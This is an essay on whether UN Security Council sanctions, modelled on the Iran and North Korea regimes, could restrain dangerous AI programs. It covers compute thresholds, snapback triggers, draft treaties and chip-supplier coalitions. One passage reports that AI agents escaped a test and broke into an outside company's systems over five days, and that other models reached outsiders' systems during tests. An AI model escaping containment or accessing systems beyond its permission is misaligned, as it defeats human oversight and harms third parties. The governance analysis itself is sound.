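In 2026 the force of the sanctions depends on whether each government applies them. Turkey voted against resolution 1929 in 2010, yet it froze the assets of listed Iranians within days of the sanctions' return. Russia rejects the return. Its ambassador said in September 2026 that Moscow "won't allow sanctions on Tehran to be reimposed under any circumstances", The National reports. The United States accuses Russia of giving Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in breach of resolution 1929, according to an editorial from VOA, the American government broadcaster. Under Russia's interpretation, such a delivery would be legal.

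The sanctions committee still handles some routine business. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes a draft report covering the first nine months, during which the committee held no meetings but received 13 requests to release frozen money. China and Russia responded to each request in writing that they didn't recognize the committee, but they apparently didn't object, so all 13 went through. However, they blocked the draft report itself and an American update to the sanctions list.

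The dispute also prevented the Council from agreeing on chairs for its other committees and working groups in 2026, according to Security Council Report. Pakistan suggested settling those appointments separately. Liberia proposed that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions until the committee could function again, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. That would restore some information, but China and Russia already reject the Secretariat's view that the sanctions are in force.

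Polyanskiy correctly warned that any sanctions that returned would last indefinitely, because resolution 2231 has no way to lift them a second time. For governments that accept the return, the Iran sanctions now have no expiry date, like the North Korean ones, and the United States can veto any attempt to lift them.

### A default for a compute threshold

A compute threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve, so the Council would need to lower it regularly, and any permanent member could veto any change. Drafters should therefore decide in advance what happens in a deadlock, for example if the Council bans training above 10^25 FLOP and then can't agree on anything for two years.

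| Default | Limit after two years of deadlock | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No end date | 10^25 FLOP | The limit no longer stops models it was meant to stop |
| Sunset after two years | None | One veto ends the ban |
| Automatic halving every eight months | 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP | The schedule may not match real progress |

The last figure comes from three halvings:

10^25 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP.

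An eight-month schedule matches the central estimate of progress mentioned earlier, but that estimate is uncertain. If the compute needed for a dangerous model halved every 14 months, it would fall to only about 3 × 10^24 in two years, and the limit would be more than twice as strict as intended. If it halved every five months, it would fall to about 3.6 × 10^23, and the limit would be more than three times as loose as intended.

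The schedule would also need a floor. Without one, the limit would fall to about 2 × 10^22 FLOP after six years of halving. Seven H100s can reach that in 90 days, so the limit would apply to ordinary university research. With a floor at 10^24, the limit would stop falling after about 27 months, and the Council would have to vote to lower it further.

A review date for the number seems better than an expiry date for the whole ban. A developer who knew when a ban would end could buy chips and prepare data beforehand, then start training the day after it ended. Still, some governments might refuse a permanent ban on a technology they don't yet understand. Galbraith points out that an easy exit can persuade a doubtful permanent member to let a resolution pass. A sunset after five or six years might be worth accepting to win that member's vote, though it would let any permanent member end the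 ban at that point.

Someone would also need the power to pause the schedule if it proved too strict. If a single permanent member had that power, the limit might never fall. Galbraith suggests that the Council could give such powers to two permanent members or to a majority of the Council. A majority looks safer here, because China and Russia already vote together on Iran and could pause the schedule whenever they liked under a two-member rule.

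### Who would accept a veto-proof trigger

Snapback could be useful if a country under AI sanctions agreed to inspections in return for chips. Suppliers would be more willing to resume sales if they knew that cheating would bring the sanctions back.

Russia and China accepted a veto-proof trigger in 2015 for a deal that they wanted and that didn't restrict their own programs. They could also use the trigger themselves, and the resolution said that the deal set no precedent for other countries. Three European governments have since used the trigger over Russian and Chinese objections, so both countries would probably resist another one. The United States liked a trigger it could pull alone, but neither it nor China is likely to accept one that other countries could use to cut off its own AI companies.

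For a smaller country's program, the Council could let sanctions return only if the United States and China both requested it. Either could block the return by refusing, but Russia, Britain and France could not, and two of the governments with most influence over the chip trade would recognize the restored sanctions. Letting one government restore sanctions alone would be easier, but more likely to lead to another disputed return. For chips, wide recognition seems more important than ease of use, since a single large supplier that rejected the sanctions could keep the program running.

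The resolution should also settle the questions that resolution 2231 left open, including whether a state that breaks or leaves the deal keeps the right to complain, and whether it must try other procedures first. The Secretary-General could then have a few days to certify that a notice met those conditions. Russia could still reject the decision, even though it had voted for the procedure.

Snapback would also have to work faster for AI. On Galbraith's reading of the Iran deal, a complaint took at least 65 days to bring the sanctions back, 35 for the dispute procedure and 30 at the Council. A training run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 370 H100s 90 days. To finish in 65 days, a program would need

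370 × 90 ÷ 65 ≈ 512 chips.

A country that already had enough chips could start training a model on the day of the complaint and finish it by the time sanctions returned. Suspending chip deliveries immediately wouldn't prevent this, so inspectors would need the power to halt large training runs while the complaint was pending.

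## Whether sanctions need a treaty and an isolated target

A complaint against an AI program presupposes a rule that the program has broken and somebody who can establish that it did. Iran had made promises under a treaty, and the IAEA could check them. A skeptic can turn this difference into an argument:

1. A treaty made the conduct of Iran and North Korea a breach.
2. A technical body could find the breach.
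3. The permanent members of the Security Council were willing to isolate both countries.
4. AI has no such treaty and no such body, and the leading programs are in the United States and China, which nobody can isolate at the UN.
5. Therefore the sanctions on Iran and North Korea are no model for AI.

The conclusion follows only if the Council needed all three conditions. Some of them may just have made its work easier.

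### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires

Article II of the NPT prohibits acquiring nuclear weapons, and Article III requires accepting IAEA inspections. Iran's breach concerned Article III. In September 2005 the IAEA's board found that Iran had failed for years to report nuclear material and the sites where it processed that material. The board didn't find that Iran had tried to make a weapon.

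The North Korean case is less clear, because North Korea may have left the treaty. Article X lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its "supreme interests". North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the withdrawal in January 2003, it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Other governments held that it had to give three months' notice again, and some doubted that its reasons qualified. NPT members never settled whether North Korea had left. At their later meetings, the chair kept its nameplate off the table to avoid ruling on the question.

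Either way of counting puts the end of the notice period in or before April 2003, more than three years before the first nuclear test. If North Korea was entitled to leave, the test did not violate the NPT. The Council acted without settling whether the withdrawal was valid. In resolution 1718, it demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and decided that the country must follow the rules for NPT members. From then on, North Korea had those duties under Chapter VII whether or not it still belonged to the treaty.

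### Bans without a treaty

No general treaty forbids countries from owning or launching ballistic missiles. The Missile Technology Control Regime covers only exports, and a 2002 code of conduct on missiles is voluntary. The Security Council still banned North Korean launches. In 2009 it extended the ban to "any launch using ballistic missile technology", which includes satellite rockets, even though North Korea had joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 three months earlier and that treaty leaves space free for every country to use.

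In resolution 1929, the Council decided that Iran must not work on missiles "capable of delivering nuclear weapons". After the 2015 deal, it only called upon Iran to avoid missiles "designed to be capable" of delivering them. Iran kept launching missiles and said it had designed them for conventional warheads. What a missile was designed for is much easier to dispute than what it can carry. An AI resolution would have the same problem, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both attackers and defenders, and its developer could nearly always deny having designed it for attacks.

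The missile bans arguably still depended on the NPT, because the Council cared about missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. This argument is fair for Iran. The North Korean ban is broader and covers short-range missiles with conventional explosives, but it also grew out of a nuclear dispute.

Resolution 1540 is a better counterexample, because it applies to countries that have done nothing wrong. The Council adopted it in April 2004, two months after Abdul Qadeer Khan publicly admitted passing on nuclear technology. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council required every state to ban private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to guard the related materials and to control their export. These duties bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Pakistan, then a Council member, objected that fifteen governments shouldn't legislate for all the others,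 but voted for the resolution.

The Council could use the same method to make every government license large training runs, guard the weights of dangerous models and control chip exports. But resolution 1540 is about "non-State actors", which it defines as people and organizations acting without a state's lawful authority. A company with a government license would fall outside that definition. A similar resolution on AI could help against thieves and unlicensed developers, but it wouldn't restrict a dangerous program that a government had approved.

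The Security Council can impose sanctions without a treaty, but a treaty helps win votes. Iran had accepted the inspection rules before anyone enforced them, so a government wary of great-power pressure could vote for sanctions without endorsing a new kind of control over its own industry.

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, already covers one danger from AI. It bans the development of biological weapons with any tool, so a member state that used a model to design one would be in breach. But the convention has no inspectors, and it doesn't apply to a developer that loses control of its model.

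### Who could establish the facts

Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes it to a board of 35 governments. The board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the Security Council. No government has a veto on the board, which has referred Iran to the Council twice.

| Vote | February 2006 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| For | 27, including China and Russia | 23 |
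| Against | Cuba, Syria and Venezuela | China, Niger and Russia |
| Abstained | 5 | 8 |

The first referral led to sanctions within eleven months. The second (votes reported by Arab News) went to a Council whose Iran committee had not met for a year. China and Russia vetoed the expert panel the following week. A technical body's finding evidently doesn't lead to sanctions by itself.

The board's vote is political, but the inspectors' findings that inform it can also support the accused country's account. In 2003 inspectors wiped surfaces at Iranian centrifuge sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran denied making the uranium and said the particles came from secondhand parts from abroad. The agency compared them with samples from Pakistan and concluded in 2005 that most of the evidence supported Iran's explanation.

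The Council has sometimes acted without such a body. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in December 2002, but it announced its 2006 nuclear test, and earthquake sensors in other countries recorded the explosion. Governments track missile launches with their own radars and satellites. Finishing a dangerous AI model involves no explosion or launch for other countries to detect, so the Council would depend much more on inspectors or on intelligence from its members.

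Relying on intelligence alone would be risky. In February 2003 the United States told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles, and American forces found none after the invasion. The Council can also create an inspectorate where none exists. It set up its first one for Iraq in 1991, when no international agency inspected chemical weapons, biological weapons or missiles.

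No existing body could investigate an AI program with comparable authority. The UN's scientific panel on AI has no inspectors. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some companies' models but relies on their cooperation. China would be very unlikely to accept a British government body's finding against a Chinese company.

Investigators can reconstruct what an AI system did if they have the records. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc 2026) reports that Hugging Face's timeline lists about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Anthropic, another American developer, has reported four cases in which its own models reached outsiders' systems during tests. This detailed evidence is public because Hugging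 Face kept logs and the companies disclosed what had happened, whereas a secret program would neither keep such logs nor disclose its incidents.

A new inspectorate would also need a standard to judge laboratories against. IAEA inspectors compare what a country has declared with what they measure. Governments haven't agreed on what an AI laboratory should declare, or on which test results would show that a model is dangerous enough to restrict.

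### A target without a protector

The skeptic's point about isolation is much stronger, as a comparison of five cases suggests.

| Case | Broken treaty promise | How others learned the facts | Did the permanent members agree on sanctions? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan, 1998 | None | Both announced them | No | Condemnation only |
| North Korean nuclear test, 2006 | Disputed | North Korean announcement and sensors | Yes | Sanctions |
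| Iranian enrichment, 2006 | Inspection duties | IAEA | Yes | Sanctions |
| North Korean long-range missile tests, 2022 | None, but earlier resolutions banned them | Governments' tracking | No | Veto |
| Iran's refusal of inspections, 2026 | Inspection duties | IAEA | No | No new sanctions |

In every row, the result matches whether the permanent members agreed. That is partly true by definition, since a resolution can't pass over a veto. But the last two rows show that good evidence of a violation isn't enough to produce agreement. China and Russia had voted for the rules that North Korea broke in 2022, but still refused to punish it.

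The United States or China could veto any measure against its own AI companies. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not from votes on sanctions. In February 2022, Russia vetoed a resolution on its own invasion of Ukraine.

The skeptic is therefore right about the leading programs. The argument doesn't rule out sanctions on a program elsewhere, if neither Washington nor Beijing wants to protect it. The most likely target would be a private group with no government behind it, or a government on bad terms with both.

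### What the Council heard about AI in 2026

Britain organized the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Russia warned against Western-led rules at the second meeting, as the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* records. The Council has debated AI repeatedly and issued statements, according to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026). The Council has not imposed any sanctions over AI.

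On 23 September 2026 France convened the first Council meeting specifically about the safety risks of more capable AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify safety claims, and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less specific, asking that governments accountable to the public shape the most important decisions, which "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone".

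Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, called for governments to license the most advanced AI. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are a marketing stunt, but argued that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behavior that summer. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry, saying they could slow down.

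None of these reported requests was for sanctions, but incident reporting and common tests would supply some of the evidence and standards that an inspectorate would need.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI. Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* reports that he also saw no reason to pause development and told other countries to write their own laws. The Indian Express adds that he wanted the Council to share good practice instead.

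Given Kratsios's position, the United States would almost certainly veto any resolution that put American developers under UN supervision. His position doesn't rule out sanctions on a foreign program, since the United States already restricts chip sales to limit foreign programs. But for the UN to impose them, Washington would have to let it decide that a kind of AI development was dangerous, and other governments could then ask why American companies were doing the same thing.

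China sounded friendlier to international rules. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and said development and security deserve equal attention. Five days later, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). These statements commit China to very little, because it could support a UN forum on AI without allowing inspectors into its data centers.

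The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. His British counterpart, Ed Miliband, argued that governments couldn't leave protecting the public to technology companies and promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The G20, a group of large economies, can prepare an agreement, but its decisions aren't binding.

The Council returned to the subject on 24 November, in a debate on resolving conflicts in an age of rapid technological change. VietnamPlus's *Việt Nam kêu gọi phát huy vai trò của công nghệ* (2026) reports that Latvia's president chaired the debate and representatives of 85 countries took part. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up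 guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted "credible and independent oversight" and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

Guterres was in effect asking governments to supply the shared rules and technical body that the skeptic says are missing. He has no power to create either. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said in the same debate that the UN Charter and existing international law remain as relevant as ever, and that no AI system can replace people in making peace, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. In those remarks he neither endorsed nor rejected Guterres's plan.

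### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have made slightly more progress. They held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they then agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents and to meet again in November.

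Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said on 10 November that he expected the US and Chinese governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's state news agency reported more generally that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The agreement concerns the use of AI in war, so it wouldn't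 limit how either country trains its models.

The American rule on rented chips took effect on the day of the meeting. Bessent told CNBC afterward that the two countries' competition for AI supremacy would not affect the agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

The governments had set the next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither appears to have announced a result.

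These are small steps, but nuclear diplomacy also began with small ones. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, banned most nuclear tests two months later, and signed the NPT in 1968. But they had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and the incidents of 2026 haven't frightened Washington and Beijing nearly as much.

### If the two powers agreed first

Supporters of AI sanctions can answer the skeptic with the history of the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals with vetoes, and no one could have isolated either of them, but in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference in Geneva. They left Article III, on inspections, blank because they still disagreed about it, and completed it the following January. France and China, the two nuclear powers that weren't central to the negotiations, didn't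 join until 1992.

By analogy, the United States and China could agree on limits for AI and then use the Security Council to apply them to everyone else. Neither would have a reason to veto rules it had written, but Russia, Britain or France could still veto them.

The two powers would soon need other countries to follow their limits. Suppose they agreed to stop training models above 10^26 FLOP because they feared what a run of 10^27 could produce. At the eight-month halving rate used earlier, the compute needed for that model falls to a tenth after

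log₂(10) × 8 ≈ 3.3 × 8 ≈ 27 months.

A third country could then build the feared model with 10^26 FLOP. The two powers would also have to keep lowering the limit together.

Great powers might also agree more easily to restrict an ally's dangerous AI program than its nuclear program. A nuclear weapon mainly threatens its owner's enemies, so a great power may tolerate an ally having one. A model that nobody can control would threaten its owner's allies too. This reasoning applies only to governments that believe a loss of control is likely, since a government that expects its ally to keep control will see the model as a useful weapon.

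The NPT is a poor precedent in one respect, because the nuclear powers limited others before they limited themselves. Article VI obliges members only to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament, and the first treaty limiting American and Soviet missiles came in 1972. The Soviet arsenal grew from roughly 10,000 warheads in 1968 to about 40,000 in 1986. An AI agreement that followed this sequence would restrict the countries that are behind while the most capable programs continued.

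### A monopoly for two countries

Countries outside the agreement would object that the two leading countries were using safety to protect their lead. India made a similar complaint about the NPT and never joined. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called the system "nuclear apartheid". In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly because they were tired of waiting for the nuclear powers to disarm.

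The complaint would have more force for AI. A country can be rich without nuclear weapons, and it can't earn much by selling them. Advanced AI models do paid work, so a country that had to stay below the limit could lose business as well as military power. At the November debate, Guterres said most states had had little say in the AI technologies that would shape their futures, and sanctions written by the United States and China would confirm that.

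The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, so a limit that applied equally to every country would answer part of the objection. But the United States and China would still have the models they had already trained and far more chips than anyone else. They would also keep their vetoes, so the Council could punish an Indian company that broke the limit, but an American company could count on an American veto.

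Smaller countries might accept this in return for something they wanted. The NPT offered its members help with civilian nuclear technology. The equivalent in an AI agreement would be reliable access to chips and to models below the limit. The United States and China are best able to provide both, but either could withhold them in a trade dispute.

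## How an AI sanctions resolution could be built

Scher and colleagues also base their draft agreement on a bargain between the United States and China, with chips for the countries that join them. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California research group whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. Their draft, from November 2025, has fifteen articles and covers most of what a sanctions resolution would need.

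### The draft agreements

An Executive Council would run the agreement. The United States and China would be its only members at first, and both would have to agree to any new decision. A technical body would do the daily work. Its director could change the training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, whereas the UN took far longer to update its nuclear list. The director's change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

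Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban threshold of 10^24 would need advance written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Because a ban on new training would not cover models that people can already download, the draft also bans using more than 10^23 FLOP to retrain them.

Within 120 days, each member would have to find every cluster on its territory more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 together, and place it in a declared building open to inspectors. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so they exempt smaller clusters. Members would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.

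Countries outside the agreement normally could not buy chips or the machines to make them. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea, by contrast, kept its reactor when it announced it was leaving the NPT. If a country worked toward superintelligence anyway, members would start with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the program's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centers, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

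The agreement's surprise inspections need the consent of both Executive Council members, so either one could refuse an inspection of its own sites. The draft instead relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to watch each other.

Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty is shorter and leaves more to be negotiated later. It would ban possessing and using models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, as well as training them. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded that limit by mid-2025, so companies would have to withdraw many of their products. Members would declare their own large stocks of chips, practice halting a training run, and report suspected violations to the Security Council. They would negotiate an inspection agency only after joining. The treaty's summary lists no export ban or other penalty for countries that don't join.

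In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, rely on threats to restrain the great powers. They argue that a state bidding for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by hacking or even by attacking data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading powers' position. For terrorists and "small pariah states", they recommend something closer to sanctions, with governments tracking chips, stopping smuggling and guarding model weights.

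These plans differ most over who to restrain. Hendrycks and colleagues would let the great powers keep building as long as none tried to dominate the others. Scher and colleagues would stop everyone, because they think a superintelligence would endanger its owner as much as anyone else.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the MIRI draft, by where enforcement would fail first as dangerous models came to need less computing power. It concludes that supervising known chips and tracking new ones would work for longer than finding hidden chips, because a small site looks like any other building. Only three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, the measure closest to the UN bans.

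### A sketch of the resolution

This illustrative resolution is built from the Iran and North Korea texts, and no government has proposed it. It targets one named program because the United States or China would veto a resolution against large training runs in general.

| Clause | Text it would copy | Change for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of a threat | 1718: "a clear threat to international peace and security" | Name the program and describe the evidence |
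| Demand | 1737: order to suspend enrichment | Suspend training above a set threshold and admit inspectors |
| Control list | 1718, paragraph 8: suppliers' lists made binding | Write a new list that includes chip-making machines and rented computing power; adopt updates unless nine Council members object |
| Catch-all | 1929: unlisted goods that "could" contribute | Presume a banned use if a data center hides its customers |
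| Exemptions | 1737: equipment for light-water reactors | Exempt small purchases, with a yearly limit for the whole country |
| End-user checks | 1737: right to check how and where Iran used exempt goods | Repeat the checks after delivery, using serial numbers and location replies |
| Asset freeze | 1718, paragraphs 8(d) and 9 | Don't exempt power for large computers; disconnect the target's chips abroad |
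| Inspections | 2270: duty to inspect all cargo | Give priority to air freight; add data centers that rent to foreigners |
| Committee | 1718, paragraph 12 | Limit holds to ten working days |
| Panel of experts | 1874: panel renewed every year | Let the Secretary-General choose the experts; keep the panel as long as the sanctions last |
| Review date | 2231: fixed dates | Review the threshold on those dates but keep the ban |

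The exemptions would be the hardest clause to write. Suppose that any buyer in the country could import up to 16 H100s, the limit in the MIRI draft. A training run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 370 of them for 90 days, so the program could collect enough through

370 ÷ 16 ≈ 23.1, or 24 front companies.

A national cap on chip imports would help. The committee's secretary could add up reported deliveries and warn exporters as the total approached the cap, as the secretary does for refined oil sold to North Korea. But a government could give every imported chip to the program, so preventing a training run of 10^24 operations would require keeping the country's whole stock below about 370 H100s, very few for any sizable country. A higher cap would be safe only if the chips stayed in buildings that inspectors could visit. In March 2026, US officials drafted a quantity-based rule that would have tied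 licenses to how much computing power a company wanted. They withdrew it before issuing it, according to Fudan University.

Checks after delivery are also difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on officials being able to verify how buyers use chips and detect resale through other countries, but don't give them the means to do either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building tamper-resistant modules into chips so that inspectors can audit the chips wherever they go. Scher and colleagues expect that it will take another two to five years to develop hardware that could resist a capable government. A resolution adopted before then would depend on people visiting data centers.

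The panel clause would remove the power that Russia and China used in 2026 to reject every expert proposed for Iran. The Council could still abolish the panel, but only with a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto. Russia and China would see the clause's purpose, but they might accept it for a target that neither wanted to protect. If they refused, the drafters should be ready to drop it, since a list and a freeze without a panel are better than no resolution.

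### An isolated state with smuggled chips

Suppose that a government with few friends has smuggled in 5,000 H100s. At the efficiency assumed earlier, it could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in

3,700 × 90 ÷ 5,000 ≈ 67 days.

With cooling, the chips would draw about 6.75 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, so investigators might never notice the building. They would need other evidence, such as serial numbers missing from a broker's stock, invoices, electricity records or a witness from the program.

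The United States and China would probably both vote for sanctions if neither had a use for the targeted government, and Russia would also have to let the resolution pass. Few states are that isolated. Russia protects North Korea, and both Russia and China protect Iran. The Council might not need to vote on chips for North Korea, because resolution 2397 arguably already bans them. It would need a new resolution to explicitly ban rented computing power or to create another panel.

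Enforcement would fall mainly to customs services in places where brokers resell chips, such as Malaysia and Singapore, and to the airlines that carry the chips. They could stop the next 5,000 chips from reaching the sanctioned country, but chips already there would keep running.

### A company or armed group

The Council already sanctions al-Qaida and Islamic State, and every UN member must freeze their assets. It could name a private AI program in the same way without accusing the government of the country where the program operates. An armed group would be the easiest target to agree on, because no permanent member would want it to have a dangerous model. A company would be harder, since its home government might see it as a valuable business and ask a permanent member for help.

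If the home government wanted to stop the program but lacked the police or expertise, other countries could help at its request. If the government refused, foreign suppliers, banks and cloud companies would have to enforce the sanctions from outside. That could work well against a group that rented its chips abroad, because the cloud company could end the training run by closing the account. Investigators would need the company's billing and network records to show that several customers were really one group. They would also need messages or testimony about the group's plans, because a small training run is not suspicious in itself.

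Sanctions would do little against a group that retrained a downloaded model. The MIRI draft allows 10^23 FLOP for retraining, which about 37 H100s, or five ordinary servers, could perform in 90 days. A customs officer or bank clerk would have no reason to notice the servers. Police and intelligence agencies would have a better chance of finding the group.

### A program in a permanent member

The country concerned would veto sanctions on its own program. Nine Council members could still put the matter on the agenda by a procedural vote, and a witness or inspector could then describe the evidence in public. The General Assembly could also recommend sanctions, but its recommendations aren't binding. It claimed the power to recommend them in its 1950 "Uniting for Peace" resolution, for cases in which a veto stops the Council from acting.

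Enforcement would therefore depend on countries that make something the program needs. The Netherlands could withhold ASML's machines, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. Both already restrict some sales to China, largely at American urging. They would be very unlikely to do the same to the United States, which helps defend both of them and supplies much of the technology in their products.

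The evidence would have to come from spying or from inspections the country had agreed to. Hendrycks and colleagues propose threatening sabotage instead of relying on sanctions or consent. The threat could deter a government that knew its rivals were watching a huge data center. But the rivals would have to judge correctly what the data center was doing, and an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war. To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clear warnings in advance, more openness about data centers, and building them far from cities. A limit that the United States and China had both accepted would be safer, and inspectors could check it more thoroughly than spies could.

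### A coalition of chip suppliers

Governments that control the chip supply can act without the Security Council. The United States coordinated its October 2022 export controls with the Netherlands and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. In December 2025, the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. About two dozen countries had joined by August 2026, according to Michael West Media's *US to tell partners to pick side in AI race with China* (2026).

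On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, agreeing to protect "sensitive technologies" together and to set up working groups. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) includes the declaration's opening.

Export control groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group share criteria for refusing exports as well as control lists, according to SIPRI. Pax Silica is not yet an equivalent group for chips. Its declaration defines sensitive technologies as those that would give "hostile actors" a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signers, according to Tseng (2026), in *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact*. That definition is too general for a customs officer to apply to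 a shipment of servers.

The coalition's reach is considerable but incomplete. The United States, Japan and South Korea, three of the main sources of advanced chips and chip-making machines, have signed. Taiwan did not sign, and the Netherlands did not at first, though NDTV's *Amid Nvidia Row, India Joins US Push To Secure AI Supply Chains* reported that it was expected to join a week later with Germany, Sweden and the European Commission. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* describes the MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress that would extend American restrictions on chip-making machines to allied suppliers such as ASML, Nikon and Canon. None of this would stop China from selling its own chips to a program that the coalition opposed, but a Security Council resolution would at least oblige China to refuse.

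Each coalition member can lawfully restrict its own exports, since world trade rules make an exception for essential security interests. China disputes how far the exception goes, and challenged the American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in 2022. The coalition can't bind countries outside it. Malaysia, which didn't sign the declaration, has no duty to seize a shipment just because ten other governments object to it. Even for the signers, the declaration stresses cooperation in enforcing one another's rules and imposes no sanctions.

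The coalition's legitimacy is weaker than its legal position. China objected to "exclusive groupings" the day after the signing. Michael West Media, citing Reuters, reported in August that Washington planned to exclude countries that also joined China's rival AI coalition, which would force Kazakhstan, a member of both, to choose. Members also have grievances. Axios reported in July, in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), that the United States was keeping the most powerful models from its allies. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, argues that an allied control system will last only if Washington offsets the uneven costs to its partners' economies.

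The coalition also mixes safety with commerce. Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads it, said in June that "we view danger in a practical way", meaning threats to infrastructure and cybersecurity (The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026)). Those dangers are real, but the declaration also aims at economic advantage. A country targeted by the coalition could reasonably ask whether the restrictions were meant to reduce the danger from its AI program or to limit competition.

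A supplier coalition could still help prepare for a Council resolution. The Council acted quickly in 2006 because the suppliers' lists already existed. If the Pax Silica governments wrote a chip list with measurable thresholds, a later resolution could cite it. China would have to accept a list from a group it considers hostile, though it voted to make the missile list binding even though it did not belong to the group that wrote it.

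### Chips already sold and chips made at home

A ban on sales comes late. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the rest, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Suppose that 1 percent of those 3.36 million chips were in hidden sites and each was as fast as an H100. They would be enough for

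33,600 ÷ 370 ≈ 90

simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^24 FLOP.

Waiting for old chips to wear out wouldn't solve the problem. If a program lost a fifth of its chips every year and couldn't replace them, it would have 0.8^3, or about 51 percent, after three years. If the computing power needed for a given model halved every eight months, it would fall in the same time by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 22.6. The remaining chips could then train a model that would originally have required

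0.51 × 22.6 ≈ 11.5 times the starting stock.

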